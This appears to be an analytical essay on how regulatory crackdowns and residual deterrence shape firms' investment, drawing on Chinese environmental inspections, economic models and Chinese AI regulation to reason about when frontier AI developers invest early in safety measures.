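In 1990, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns. Fifteen showed an initial deterrent effect. In most of the longer crackdowns, this effect began to fade after a short time, sometimes while the extra police were still there. But in five studies with later data, deterrence continued well after the crackdown ended, an effect Sherman named "residual deterrence". In two cases, it lasted longer than the crackdown itself.

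Sherman suggested that police might do better with short crackdowns that rotate between targets, leaving each one before the effect fades. The residual deterrence would then require no extra policing. As Eeckhout and colleagues note, Sherman also advised police to publicise the start of a crackdown and keep the end secret, and warned that the bluff could stop working if they overused it. A power company can see that the inspectors have left, whereas a drunk driver may not know whether the extra patrols have stopped. The company may still be unsure how strict the local officials will be.

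In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) explain the effect without assuming that a bluff fools anyone. In their model, a regulator faces a new firm in each period. The firm decides whether to break a rule and the regulator decides whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. Catching an offender is worth y to the regulator, and inspecting costs it i. If it did not inspect in the previous period, inspecting also requires a start-up cost S, for example to hire specialists or learn how an industry works.

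Consider a single period, and let q be the probability that the firm offends. Inspecting brings the regulator an expected benefit of qy, so it breaks even when

q = i / y if it inspected in the previous period, and

q = (i + S) / y if it did not.

With i = 10, S = 20 and y = 100, these probabilities are 10% and 30%. Firms end up offending at about these rates. If they offended more often, the regulator would always inspect, making offending unprofitable. The regulator would never inspect if they offended less often, so they could then offend safely.

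When the regulator convicts a firm, other firms learn that the regulator has already paid the start-up cost of inspecting and may keep inspecting even if few of them offend, so they offend less. As time passes without another conviction, firms think it more likely that the regulator has stopped, and offending climbs back to its old level. The same pattern appears in the full model, where the regulator also considers future periods. This residual deterrence after a conviction disappears when the start-up cost shrinks to zero.

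If the model is right, a firm can judge whether enforcement will last by whether the agency keeps the capacity it has built. China's antitrust authority enlarged its staff during the crackdown on platforms, which makes each later case easier to start. The environmental inspections left much less lasting capacity, because officials chose new team members for each round and the teams left after about a month.

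There is some evidence that the mechanism works on companies. Dilmé and Garrett cite research showing that when American regulators fined a paper mill for water pollution, other mills nearby committed fewer violations. However, in an earlier version of the model, Dilmé and Garrett (2015) found that raising the penalty could increase offending in the long run, because the regulator would inspect less often and so convict fewer firms. They caution that this result depends on details of the model.

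For questions about investment, the model's bigger limitation is that each firm exists for one period and makes one choice, so it can't buy anything that lasts. The model can explain why firms behave well for a while after a conviction, but it can't show whether they build anything that would keep them safe later.

### Announced checks and surprise action

The case for concentrated enforcement comes mainly from Eeckhout and colleagues' model. Their brown-eyed citizens example, in which concentrated checks halve the number of offenders, is a special case. In the general model, a person gains x from offending and receives a penalty T if the police are monitoring them, which happens with probability p. The person offends if x is greater than pT. Whether the police should concentrate their checks depends on how quickly offending falls as p rises.

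Concentrating enforcement helps when moderate enforcement achieves little and intense enforcement achieves a lot. Suppose that 50% of people offend if nobody checks them, none do if they are certain to be checked, and the police can check half the population. If spreading the checks evenly, so that everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, only reduces offending to 40%, then concentrating them works better. Checking one half of the population with certainty and ignoring the other half reduces offending to 25%, the average of zero and 50%. But if spreading the checks evenly reduces offending to 10%, it works better than concentrating them, which still leaves 25% offending.

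Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on speeding in a Belgian province, where police announced in advance which stretch of road they would monitor in a six-hour period. On the two main motorways, an announcement raised a driver's chance of being monitored more than tenfold, from 1–2% to 20–24%. It reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 5% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical method.

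These results cover behaviour during a crackdown, not afterwards. As Karplus and Wu point out, a driver can easily speed up again after passing the camera. That hardly matters on a motorway, where each slower journey is safer whatever the driver does the next day. A month of cleaner air is also worth having. Reversals are a much bigger problem when the government wants firms to build something that takes years.

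Several of the model's assumptions fail when a government cracks down on an industry by surprise. The most important of these assumptions is that targets know beforehand that they are targets. If the police secretly chose to check only brown-eyed citizens, everyone would expect a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders would offend as before. China's tutoring companies were in this position in July 2021, so the prospect of a crackdown could not have improved their behaviour.

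Targets must also be unable to leave the targeted group. People can't change their eye colour, and few drivers would swap a motorway for slow country roads to avoid a speed check. But companies can move some work abroad or say they belong to a different industry, as Ant did when it called itself a technology company.

The model also assumes that the police follow the plan they announced. The Belgian police set their schedule at least a month ahead and seem to have always kept to it. But China eased its crackdown on platforms when the economy weakened, and the American securities regulator dropped its case against Coinbase after an election. Firms that have seen regulators change course have good reason to doubt the next announcement.

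Finally, regulators rarely choose their targets arbitrarily, unlike the police in the model. This difference could improve deterrence because it gives firms a reason to avoid causing visible harm, though it also gives them a reason to hide the harm they do cause.

The theory therefore supports checks that rotate between groups on a published schedule, but gives little support to surprise crackdowns.

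### Repeated campaigns and officials' careers

The power plants had little reason to expect the inspectors back, because the government did not announce that it would repeat the inspections until December 2017, after the first round had ended. There is some evidence that firms behave differently when they expect another visit.

Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023) argue in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* that campaigns are most useful when an industry has captured its regulator. Local environmental bureaus in China depended on city governments for money and staff, and the cities depended on large firms for growth. Shen and colleagues measured a firm's bargaining power by its share of its city's industrial output, and counted violations using automatic smokestack monitors. Powerful firms had more violations than other firms, but the gap shrank once the inspections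 began and was no longer statistically significant by 2018, between the first and second rounds.

The chilli sauce maker Laoganma, a big taxpayer in the city of Guiyang, shows how this could work. To attract one of its factories, the local government had signed a contract restricting environmental enforcement against the company. Inspectors who arrived in April 2017 received 19 complaints about greasy fumes in three days, and questioned the company four times that year. Laoganma reportedly solved the problem by adopting new technology and relocating a factory. Unlike a scrubber, a factory move is very expensive to reverse, so this change probably outlasted the inspectors' attention.

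The statistical result is limited evidence of lasting compliance because it measures the gap in violations between powerful and ordinary firms, not the total. If a powerful firm commits 20 violations and an ordinary one 10, and later both commit 20, the gap has closed but pollution is worse. The inspection teams also visited every province, which left no uninspected group for comparison. The result is compatible with the rebound at power plants, since violations could have risen again by similar amounts at both kinds of firm.

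Firms can also learn from repeated campaigns that the regulator is not serious. Wu (2023), in *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, studied return visits made about two years after the first round. These had a smaller effect on pollution, apparently because plants had learned from the first visit what to expect. Wu found signs that the effect might last longer when central officials paid direct attention to the plants that outranked their city governments. Regular campaigns seem more likely to work if firms expect consequences each time, rather than just another month of inspections.

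How targets affect local officials' careers may matter more than either kind of campaign. *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control* (Shen, 2022) compares two five-year plans that set the same national target for reducing sulphur dioxide. Between 2001 and 2005, missing the target did little harm to a local leader's career, and national emissions rose by 28%. From 2006 the Communist Party made such targets a firm condition for promotion, and emissions fell by 14% over the next five years.

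Shen also looked at how enforcement changed during each leader's time in office, measuring it by the share of sulphur dioxide that local industry removed before it reached the air. In cities with demanding targets, this share fell by 0.28 for each year in office under the first plan, and by only about 0.05 under the second. The direction of the first estimate is more believable than its size, because the average share was 0.36 and a fall of 0.28 a year would bring a typical city to zero within two years. The estimate also rests on only 32 cities, and the effect was not significant when Shen included all the cities with binding targets.

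In 2006 the government also closed small, inefficient power plants, hired more inspectors, and raised the pollution charge to 1.26 yuan per kilogram, slightly above the average cost of removing the gas. Until then, many firms had found it cheaper to pay the charge than to clean up. These measures probably explain part of the national decline, but they support the same general conclusion that firms kept their pollution down more consistently when they and their local regulators had a reason to do so every month.

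Permanent rules do not guarantee honest compliance. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO₂ emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) found that sulphur dioxide fell substantially after a tougher national standard took effect, according to both satellites and the plants' own monitors. The two sources agreed less well where the limits had tightened most, which might mean that some plants there under-reported their pollution.

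### Which AI safety spending is easy to undo

These findings come from power plants, motorists and industries other than AI, so applying them to frontier AI developers is an inference. The evidence on scrubbers suggests asking how much a developer would save by stopping a safety measure, how much the measure would cost to undo, and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

By this test, the filters that block dangerous requests are probably the easiest measure to undo. They use computing power in every conversation, and they annoy customers when they block something harmless. A developer could loosen them within minutes, and outsiders might not find out for some time. Longer testing before a release, contracts with outside experts and monitoring of the company's own use of its models are similar, since each has a continuing cost the developer can cut.

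Safety staff are harder to classify. Dismissing them saves a lot of money, but good replacements are difficult to find, so a developer that expects scrutiny to return may prefer to keep them. It could also move them to other work without changing the headcount or the wage bill.

Security that a developer has built into its hardware and networks should last longer than rules about which employees can access a model's weights, because the rules are much easier to relax, while tearing out the security would cost money and save little. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is also fairly durable for that model, since putting the knowledge back would require more training. But the developer decides again with each new model, so the change may last only until the next one.

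The knowledge gained under a crackdown will probably last longest. A developer that learns how to test whether its model can help with a cyberattack will still know how after the inspectors leave, although it will have to update the tests as models improve. In this respect, an AI crackdown could have more lasting effects than the Chinese inspections, because the power plants already knew how to run a scrubber. But knowing how to run a test does not give a company a reason to keep running it.

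The deadline is also likely to affect which changes a developer makes. Karplus and Wu note that the inspections were short compared with the time a plant would need to recover the cost of permanent equipment. A developer with a few days to satisfy a regulator would probably tighten its filters and delay a release, because it could not redesign its security in that time.

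## How the prospect of a crackdown affects the decision to invest early

A frontier developer that expects a crackdown can prepare for it, but it has to pay now for preparations that will help only if the crackdown comes and they turn out to be the right ones. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the decision depends on.

### A simple model

Suppose that one crackdown is coming, at a yearly rate h. If h is 0.1, the average wait is ten years. A firm discounts future money at a yearly rate r and loses L if it is unprepared when the crackdown arrives. Preparation costs c, paid once and in advance. With probability q, the preparation fits the rule that the government eventually imposes and averts a share s of the loss. Otherwise it averts nothing.

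The firm does not know the date, so it averages the discounted loss over all possible dates, which gives L × h/(h + r). It should invest now if

q · s · L · h/(h + r) > c.

Let L be $1,000 million, and let h and r both be 0.1. The expected loss is then worth $500 million today. If q is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the firm should pay up to 0.5 × 0.6 × $500 million = $150 million to prepare.

If the crackdown hits careful and careless firms almost equally, s might be only 0.1, and preparation is worth 25. If s stays at 0.6 but the firm is impatient, with r at 0.4, the expected loss falls to 200 and preparation is worth 60. A start-up that may run out of money within two years could easily discount the future that steeply.

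Much safety work is a running cost, such as salaries and monitoring. If the firm pays for preparation every year until the crackdown arrives, it should pay up to q · s · L · h a year, which is 30 with the original numbers. The discount rate doesn't affect this limit, because each year's payment buys protection for that year. An impatient firm therefore has less reason than a patient one to build expensive security, but just as much reason to employ people who test its models.

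Under steady enforcement, an unprepared firm would instead pay penalties of 50 every year. With r at 0.1, these are worth 50/0.1 = 500 today, the same as the crackdown. But the firm can now see what the regulator punishes, so we can set q to 1, and we assume that preparation averts 90% of the penalties. The firm should then pay up to 450 to prepare, three times as much as before.

The whole gap comes from q and s. If a firm could predict the crackdown's rules perfectly and avert 90% of the loss, preparing for the crackdown would also be worth 450. In this simple version, avoiding a sudden loss is worth as much as avoiding a gradual one of the same expected size.

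Managers' short-sightedness does not explain the gap either. With r at 0.4, the steady penalties are worth only 125 today and the crackdown is worth 200, because the penalties go on for ever while the crackdown will probably come within ten years. Preparation is then worth 112.5 under steady enforcement and 60 under the crackdown, so impatience reduces the ratio between them from three to less than two.

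The loss L should be the loss that remains after the government eases any of its restrictions. If a firm expects to recover 400 of a 1,000 loss this way, L is 600, and the firm should spend only 90 on preparation.

### Waiting for better information

In the basic model, a firm gains nothing by waiting. If preparation is worth its cost today, it will still be worth it next year, and the crackdown might come in between. Waiting becomes attractive only if the firm expects to learn something in the meantime.

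Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book is the standard account of this idea. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 to build and then makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an average profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, brings an average of $386. The firm should build now only if the factory costs less than $642, even though building now would be profitable on average at any cost below $1,100.

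The argument applies only if the firm can postpone the investment but can't undo it. The effect can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) calculated that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

A developer that expects a crackdown may still do better to wait before preparing for it. Suppose preparing costs 100, and the preparations have a 50% chance of fitting the coming rule. They are worth 300 if they fit and nothing if they don't, so investing now is worth 150 − 100 = 50 on average. If no crackdown comes within a year, the developer will learn whether the preparations fit, and it can then invest only if they do. Allowing for a year's discounting and the risk of a crackdown in the meantime, waiting is worth about 0.82 × 0.5 × (300 − 100) = 82. The option to wait lowers the most the developer should pay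 today from 150 to about 46.

Waiting is more dangerous when a crackdown is imminent. If the yearly rate of crackdowns were 0.5 instead of 0.1, preparation would be worth 250, and the developer should spend up to about 155 on it today.

Waiting for news about a rule helps a developer only if the news comes early enough to act on before enforcement begins. The value of waiting should therefore matter most when a government has published a draft rule or a court is about to decide a case. Before a surprise crackdown, uncertainty discourages investment mainly by lowering q.

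American power plants behaved much as the theory predicts while they waited for a court ruling. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency announced a rule to cut sulphur dioxide emissions in the eastern states from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas sued to be exempted. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) found that coal plants in those three states installed fewer scrubbers than plants in other states under the rule, and relied more on emission permits and low-sulphur coal, which they could stop buying at any time. In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas, whose plants then became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants unsure whether the rule would apply to them cut their pollution by 13% less on average, and that the delay added $124 million to compliance costs.

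The lawsuits also made it less likely that these plants would face the rule at all, which is like lowering h. That alone would discourage early investment, and it could also explain why the plants caught up after the ruling. Dorsey's results show that doubt about a rule delays investment, but not how much of the delay comes from the value of waiting.

In a survey experiment, *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) asked 830 German manufacturers to judge hypothetical green investments, and randomly varied the expected carbon price and the uncertainty around it. Firms facing an expected price of €175, give or take 100%, were about as willing to invest as firms facing a price of €50 with no uncertainty. Firms that saw a high risk of policy reversal responded only about half as strongly to higher prices, which suggests that expecting an easing could also discourage investment.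 However, the manufacturers were not spending real money, and the researchers could not randomly assign beliefs about reversal.

Other evidence shows companies investing despite the uncertainty. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied German electricity companies that did not know how the European carbon trading scheme would develop. The companies did not necessarily postpone their investments. Some wanted to secure resources before competitors did, some could combine the investment with what they already had, and some were under pressure from society to act. An AI developer might likewise hire scarce security engineers before its competitors do. The case study covered 80% of German power generation, but it shows only that firms can have good reasons not to wait, not how often firms act on them.

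Studies disagree about whether policy uncertainty raises or lowers firms' research spending. *Waiting or Acting* found that polluting firms in the United States did more green research when environmental regulation was uncertain. But *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) found that uncertainty reduced investment and research more at firms more exposed to climate change. *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment* (Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, 2023) found that Chinese firms cut green research when government subsidies became less certain.

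Part of the disagreement may come from what the firms were uncertain about. An unreliable subsidy makes an investment less valuable, whereas a possible penalty makes it more valuable. In a conference paper, Wang found that polluting firms adopted more abatement technology when climate policy was uncertain, but they were also more likely to face penalties and enforcement at those times. The firms may have been responding more to a tougher regulator than to uncertainty.

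Removing uncertainty early can also help firms more than the public. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2025) estimated that American coal generators at one point saw only a 43% chance that the government would enforce a rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. Settling the question early would have raised the generators' profits by $1.39 billion, but also the costs of pollution by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion.

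### Acting early to forestall a law

A firm may be able to lower the chance of a crackdown by making improvements voluntarily. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that citizens find it expensive to organise and campaign for a law. Suppose that a law would be worth 100 to them and a campaign would cost 60. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 45 to them, the law would add only 55, which is less than the cost of the campaign. The citizens then have no reason to campaign, and the companies avoid the law by doing less than it would have required.

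Data on toxic chemicals support the theory. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced their releases when the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups to measure that threat. But areas with many conservationists may differ in other ways. For instance, residents may complain directly to a factory, which could lead it to cut releases even without the threat of a new law.

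In the simple model, acting early in this way lowers h, the yearly rate of a crackdown. If restraint by a whole industry cut h from 0.1 to 0.05, an unprepared firm's expected loss would fall from 500 to 333, a saving of 167. But each firm would prefer to leave the restraint to the others. In an industry of ten similar firms, one firm acting alone might cut h only to 0.095. That would save the ten firms about 128 in total, but the firm that acted would get only about 13 of it.

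Frontier AI has few developers, so free-riding should be less of a problem than in an industry with hundreds of firms. But one careless developer could cause an accident that leads to a crackdown on all of them.

Voluntary measures can satisfy the people who might otherwise demand a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules, especially when every company in the industry joined.

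The prospect of a crackdown gives developers a reason to invest early, but mainly in measures that outsiders can see and that all developers can agree on. A published safety framework would fit both criteria well. Better protection of model weights might prevent more harm, but few voters or activists could tell whether it was any good.

Voluntary measures can also fail to prevent a law. California made safety frameworks compulsory even though the major AI developers already had them.

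### The risk of showing that a standard is cheap

A company that shows how cheaply it can meet a standard may face a stricter one. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models a regulator that wants an industry to develop cleaner technology but cannot commit to a standard in advance. If the regulator does not know how much the industry could achieve, the industry has a reason to invest too little. Some analysts have accused American car makers of delaying emission standards in the 1970s by deliberately slowing their research.

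Puller (2006) showed in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* that competition can remove most of this problem. In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, and companies then do research to make it cheaper to meet. The regulator sees the results and may change the standard before the companies compete for customers.

In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist facing a regulator that might change the standard does no research. The regulator then requires it to remove 77% of the pollution from each unit it produces. If the regulator can commit to a standard in advance, the monopolist does some research and the standard is 90%.

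With two competing companies, the regulator's commitment to a standard hardly matters. Without it, research falls only from 0.10 to 0.08 on Puller's scale, and the standard from 98% to 97%. If one company held back on research, the other could develop the cheaper technology and benefit from a strict standard that raised its rival's costs. A company that can comply much more cheaply than its rival may even do more research if the regulator is free to tighten the standard later.

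The chemical company DuPont may have followed this strategy. It spent more than $400 million on substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, while its smaller competitors lagged behind. It also supported the international agreement to limit CFCs. Some analysts believed it wanted to hurt its rivals.

The oil company Unocal gained even more directly. It gave Californian regulators its research on cleaner petrol without telling them about its pending patents. The state then adopted standards that overlapped with the patents, and courts let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed one of them.

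Both companies could keep rivals from using their discoveries, at least for a while. In Puller's example with two companies and no commitment, research falls from 0.08 to 0.06 if 20% of each company's technology spills over to the other, and to zero if 80% does. Developers that publish their safety research give away most of the advantage, so they have less to gain from a strict rule based on it. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the exact assumptions, so the numbers are weak evidence of how large these effects would be in AI.

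In the simple model, a developer raises q by persuading officials to base the rule on its own methods. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of preparing rises from 150 to 240. But suppose the developer's success leads officials to impose a stricter rule, which costs it an extra 200 when the crackdown comes. That extra cost is worth 100 today, so the value of preparing falls from 150 to 50.

A developer worried about the ratchet could still invest if it kept the results secret. The ratchet therefore gives developers more reason to hide good safety work than to avoid doing it, although some tests are hard to hide from a regulator with access to the company's records.

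The prospect of strict enforcement can encourage research even when enforcement is not certain. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that in some settings a government does best when there is some chance, but no certainty, that it will regulate. This supports the use of threats, though a calculated threat differs from a change of course without warning.

### Growing too large to ban

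A developer could also spend its money on becoming hard to shut down. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. These companies start in a legal grey area, grow before regulators can respond, and then ask their customers for political support.

Uber repeatedly mobilised its users against regulation. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, tried to restrict the company, it added a "de Blasio" button to its app that always showed a 25-minute wait, supposedly what users would face under his proposal. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan, at least for a time. The fantasy sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel paid millions of dollars to settle investigations, according to University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2017), but also mobilised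 users to help win laws that allowed their businesses to operate.

Suppose a developer can spend 100 on either preparation or growth, and growth would cut the yearly rate of a crackdown from 0.1 to 0.05. Growth would reduce its expected loss by 167, compared with 150 for preparation, before counting any extra revenue. But a larger company has more to lose. If growth raises its loss in a crackdown from 1,000 to 1,500, its expected loss returns to the original 500, so growth gives it no protection.

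Ant's size did not protect it, and India's government treated the gaming companies' large number of players as evidence of harm. Growth seems to protect a company best when its users value the service, can pressure the officials who would restrict it, and do not look like its victims.

Pollman said in *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) that regulatory entrepreneurship suits well-funded, well-connected start-ups that can grow quickly and have mass appeal. The companies behind popular chatbots fit that description. Their users might defend access to a chatbot but would probably care less if a regulator stopped the developer from training its next model.

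As with crackdowns, the famous cases are a biased sample. Among the failures, Barry and Pollman mention a group that spent more than $20 million trying to legalise marijuana in Ohio with exclusive growing rights for its backers.

### Losses that a company cannot pay

A company's owners normally cannot lose more than the company is worth, because they do not have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose a developer is worth 700. A crackdown then costs its owners 700 instead of 1,000 if it is unprepared, and still costs them 400 if its preparations fit. Preparation therefore saves them 300, half as much as before, and is worth 75 today. If the developer is worth only 400, the crackdown bankrupts it either way, and its owners gain nothing from preparing.

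Steady penalties of 50 a year do not have this effect on a company that can pay them out of its income. Bankruptcy can therefore make a crackdown a weaker incentive than steady enforcement even when q, s and the average penalty are the same.

Managers may have even less to fear than owners. Barry and Pollman quote Yishan Wong, a technology investor and former chief executive of Reddit, who wrote that the officers of a start-up that breaks the law in a fairly minor way "bear little personal risk besides opportunity cost". The early shutdown of India's money games suggests that criminal penalties change this.

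Pollution control provides some indirect evidence. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) found that financially constrained firms were less likely to invest in reducing pollution and more likely to release toxic chemicals, and that uncertainty about future rules strengthened this pattern. But these firms may have been unable to borrow the money, which would produce the same result even if their owners had to pay every penalty in full.

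The largest AI developers could probably survive most fines, but they could not pay the damages from a catastrophe that killed large numbers of people. The threat of damages would therefore give them too little reason to prevent one.

### Races between rivals

Preparation costs a developer money, and the delay may also let a rival get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by taking less care. They found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's capabilities.

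Their model has no regulator, but a race is easy to add to the simple model of a crackdown. Suppose two developers can each prepare at a cost of 60, and preparation is worth 150 to each. If only one prepares, its products are delayed and it loses business worth 100 to the other. The table shows what developer A gains compared with the case where neither prepares.

| | B prepares | B does not prepare |
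|---|---|---|
| A prepares | 150 − 60 = 90 | 150 − 60 − 100 = −10 |
| A does not prepare | 100 | 0 |

A is better off not preparing, whether or not B does. B is in the same position, so neither prepares, although each would gain 90 if both did. Under steady enforcement, with preparation worth 450, each developer would gain by preparing, whether or not the other did.

A crackdown can also reward a developer that prepares, if regulators stop unprepared companies from selling and let prepared ones continue. Suppose a developer that prepared alone would take business worth 400 from its rival during the crackdown, provided that its preparations fit the rule. That prospect is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100 today, enough to offset the business it lost by moving slowly. Preparing alone now brings 90 instead of −10, and failing to prepare when the rival does brings 0 instead of 100, so both developers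 prepare.

The e-cigarette makers that won early permission had some chance of this reward, but China's tutoring companies had none because the government closed the whole market.

*Green Technology Development and Adoption* (Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf, 2019) uses a model to show that a higher chance of strict enforcement leads more firms to adopt a green technology that is already available. When competition is intense, however, it may discourage a firm from developing the technology at all. If AI is similar, the threat of a crackdown could spread known tests and filters but, under intense competition, slow research on safety problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

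### When a cycle raises early investment and when it lowers it

A cycle can produce more early investment than steady enforcement with the same average cost if steady enforcement does little to reward good conduct. Suppose routine inspectors find fault with every firm, so preparation averts only 40% of the steady penalties even when q is 1 and is worth 200. If firms can mostly predict the rules of a crackdown, and the crackdown largely spares those that prepared, q might be 0.8 and s might be 0.7, which would make preparation worth 280.

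The conditions that favour early investment under a cycle are that

- developers can predict what the rule will require, even if they cannot predict the date;
- regulators judge each developer separately and let the prepared ones keep operating;
- developers' own behaviour affects whether the crackdown comes;
- developers can survive the crackdown and do not expect the government to relent soon.

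A cycle of tolerance and crackdown lowers early investment when officials choose the rules at the last minute, ban whole products or punish every company alike. Developers also invest less early on when they expect to learn something useful before the crackdown, can't afford the penalties, would lose customers by moving first, or can protect themselves more cheaply through growth and lobbying. The surprise crackdowns in China and India had several of these features, so developers who expect another like them would probably delay investing. A published schedule of strict checks on each developer separately could lead them to invest earlier.

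The effect may also differ between safety work and compliance work. Safety work depends less on guessing the rule correctly, so it has a higher q, but it may have a lower s if inspectors check only the paperwork. The simple model also leaves out the accidents that safety work prevents.

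## How Chinese AI developers have prepared for tighter rules

Chinese AI developers have good reason to expect a crackdown. Some belong to companies that regulators punished between 2020 and 2022, and the government has tightened and loosened its AI policy before. Developers have built large systems to control their models' output to the public. Work on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, is harder to find, and the clearest examples date from the last months of 2026.

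### Four periods of AI policy

In 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divided Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. In the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020, the government aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and regulated it very little. China's share of global equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. In the "Crackdown Era", which lasted until late 2022, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and officials believed the industry could cope with strict rules. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

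ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence. China's economy was weak, and the United States had just restricted exports of advanced chips. In the "Catch-Up Era" that followed, regulators softened their plans, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence over AI policy. The "Crossroads Era" began in early 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to the best American ones.

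The Carnegie researchers attribute these swings to leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. Leaders tighten control when both are strong and loosen it when both are weak. Since 2025 the technology has looked strong and the economy weak, which they call the first such split since 2017.

But the first period doesn't quite fit this explanation. Growth was steady at around 6.5%, yet China's leaders thought the country was behind in AI and regulated it lightly. Their confidence in China's AI may therefore matter more than growth. If so, developers should have expected tighter rules after DeepSeek's success, even in a weak economy. Three completed periods are too few to settle which matters more.

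### How the 2023 rules became milder

The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. The draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data and their models' output were true and accurate, a standard no language model can meet. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing changes. The search company Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month earlier, lobbied quietly.

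In July, seven agencies issued a much milder version, the Interim Measures, with the planning agency as second signatory. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) compares the two texts.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No explicit exemption for research or business use | Only services open to the public in China |
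| Accuracy | Developers must ensure it | Developers must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Adjust the model within three months to prevent it | No deadline |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for unethical conduct that is legal | Warnings or limits are enough, and only for illegal conduct |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban dropped |

Zhang describes the change in the accuracy rule as a move from strict liability towards negligence. That gives developers more reason to prepare, because they can now defend themselves by showing what they did to prevent an error.

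The episode also showed developers that they could change a rule within three months by arguing against it. Sheehan (2024) reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that technology companies had earlier persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more sinister "deepfakes".

### What a developer must do before launch

Before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a developer must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Zhang wrote in 2024 that no other country required anything like this licence. The registry dates from the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022 and required companies to submit basic information about an algorithm and assess its security themselves.

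TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, turned the assessment for generative AI into a set of tests. Under the version it issued in February 2024, a developer must

- check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable;
- ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
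- show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything political. The tests mostly cover risks related to political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights. TC260 also told developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks.

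The Cyberspace Administration registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie researchers. They take the increase as a sign that officials are confident the state can control what models generate. It could also mean that developers had learned how to pass the registration review.

### Zhang's forecast and the opposing view

Zhang argues that China is lenient on AI for strategic reasons. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its interests. Competition with the United States and a weak economy make it even less willing to impose them. Harms such as discrimination and job losses had not yet threatened political stability when Zhang was writing. In Zhang's view, the Interim Measures signalled to agencies and courts that they should treat AI companies gently, much as "Internet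 Plus" had done for platforms.

But companies can't rely on this leniency. Zhang points out that measures labelled interim commit the government to little. In an interview republished in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang warned that today's lax approach "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports Zhang's view that a massive abuse of AI that threatened social stability might cause a sudden turn to stricter regulation. Internet regulators who worry about political content would then probably prevail over officials who want faster progress, though Zhang does not predict when this might happen.

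Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a more gradual process for AI. In 2021 and 2022, China became the first country to bring into effect detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and the companies' own policy staff shaped these rules over several years. In 2020, for example, a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed drivers to take risks. Public anger followed, and within a year regulators had drafted protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. A company that followed such debates would have had far more notice than Ant or the tutoring companies did.

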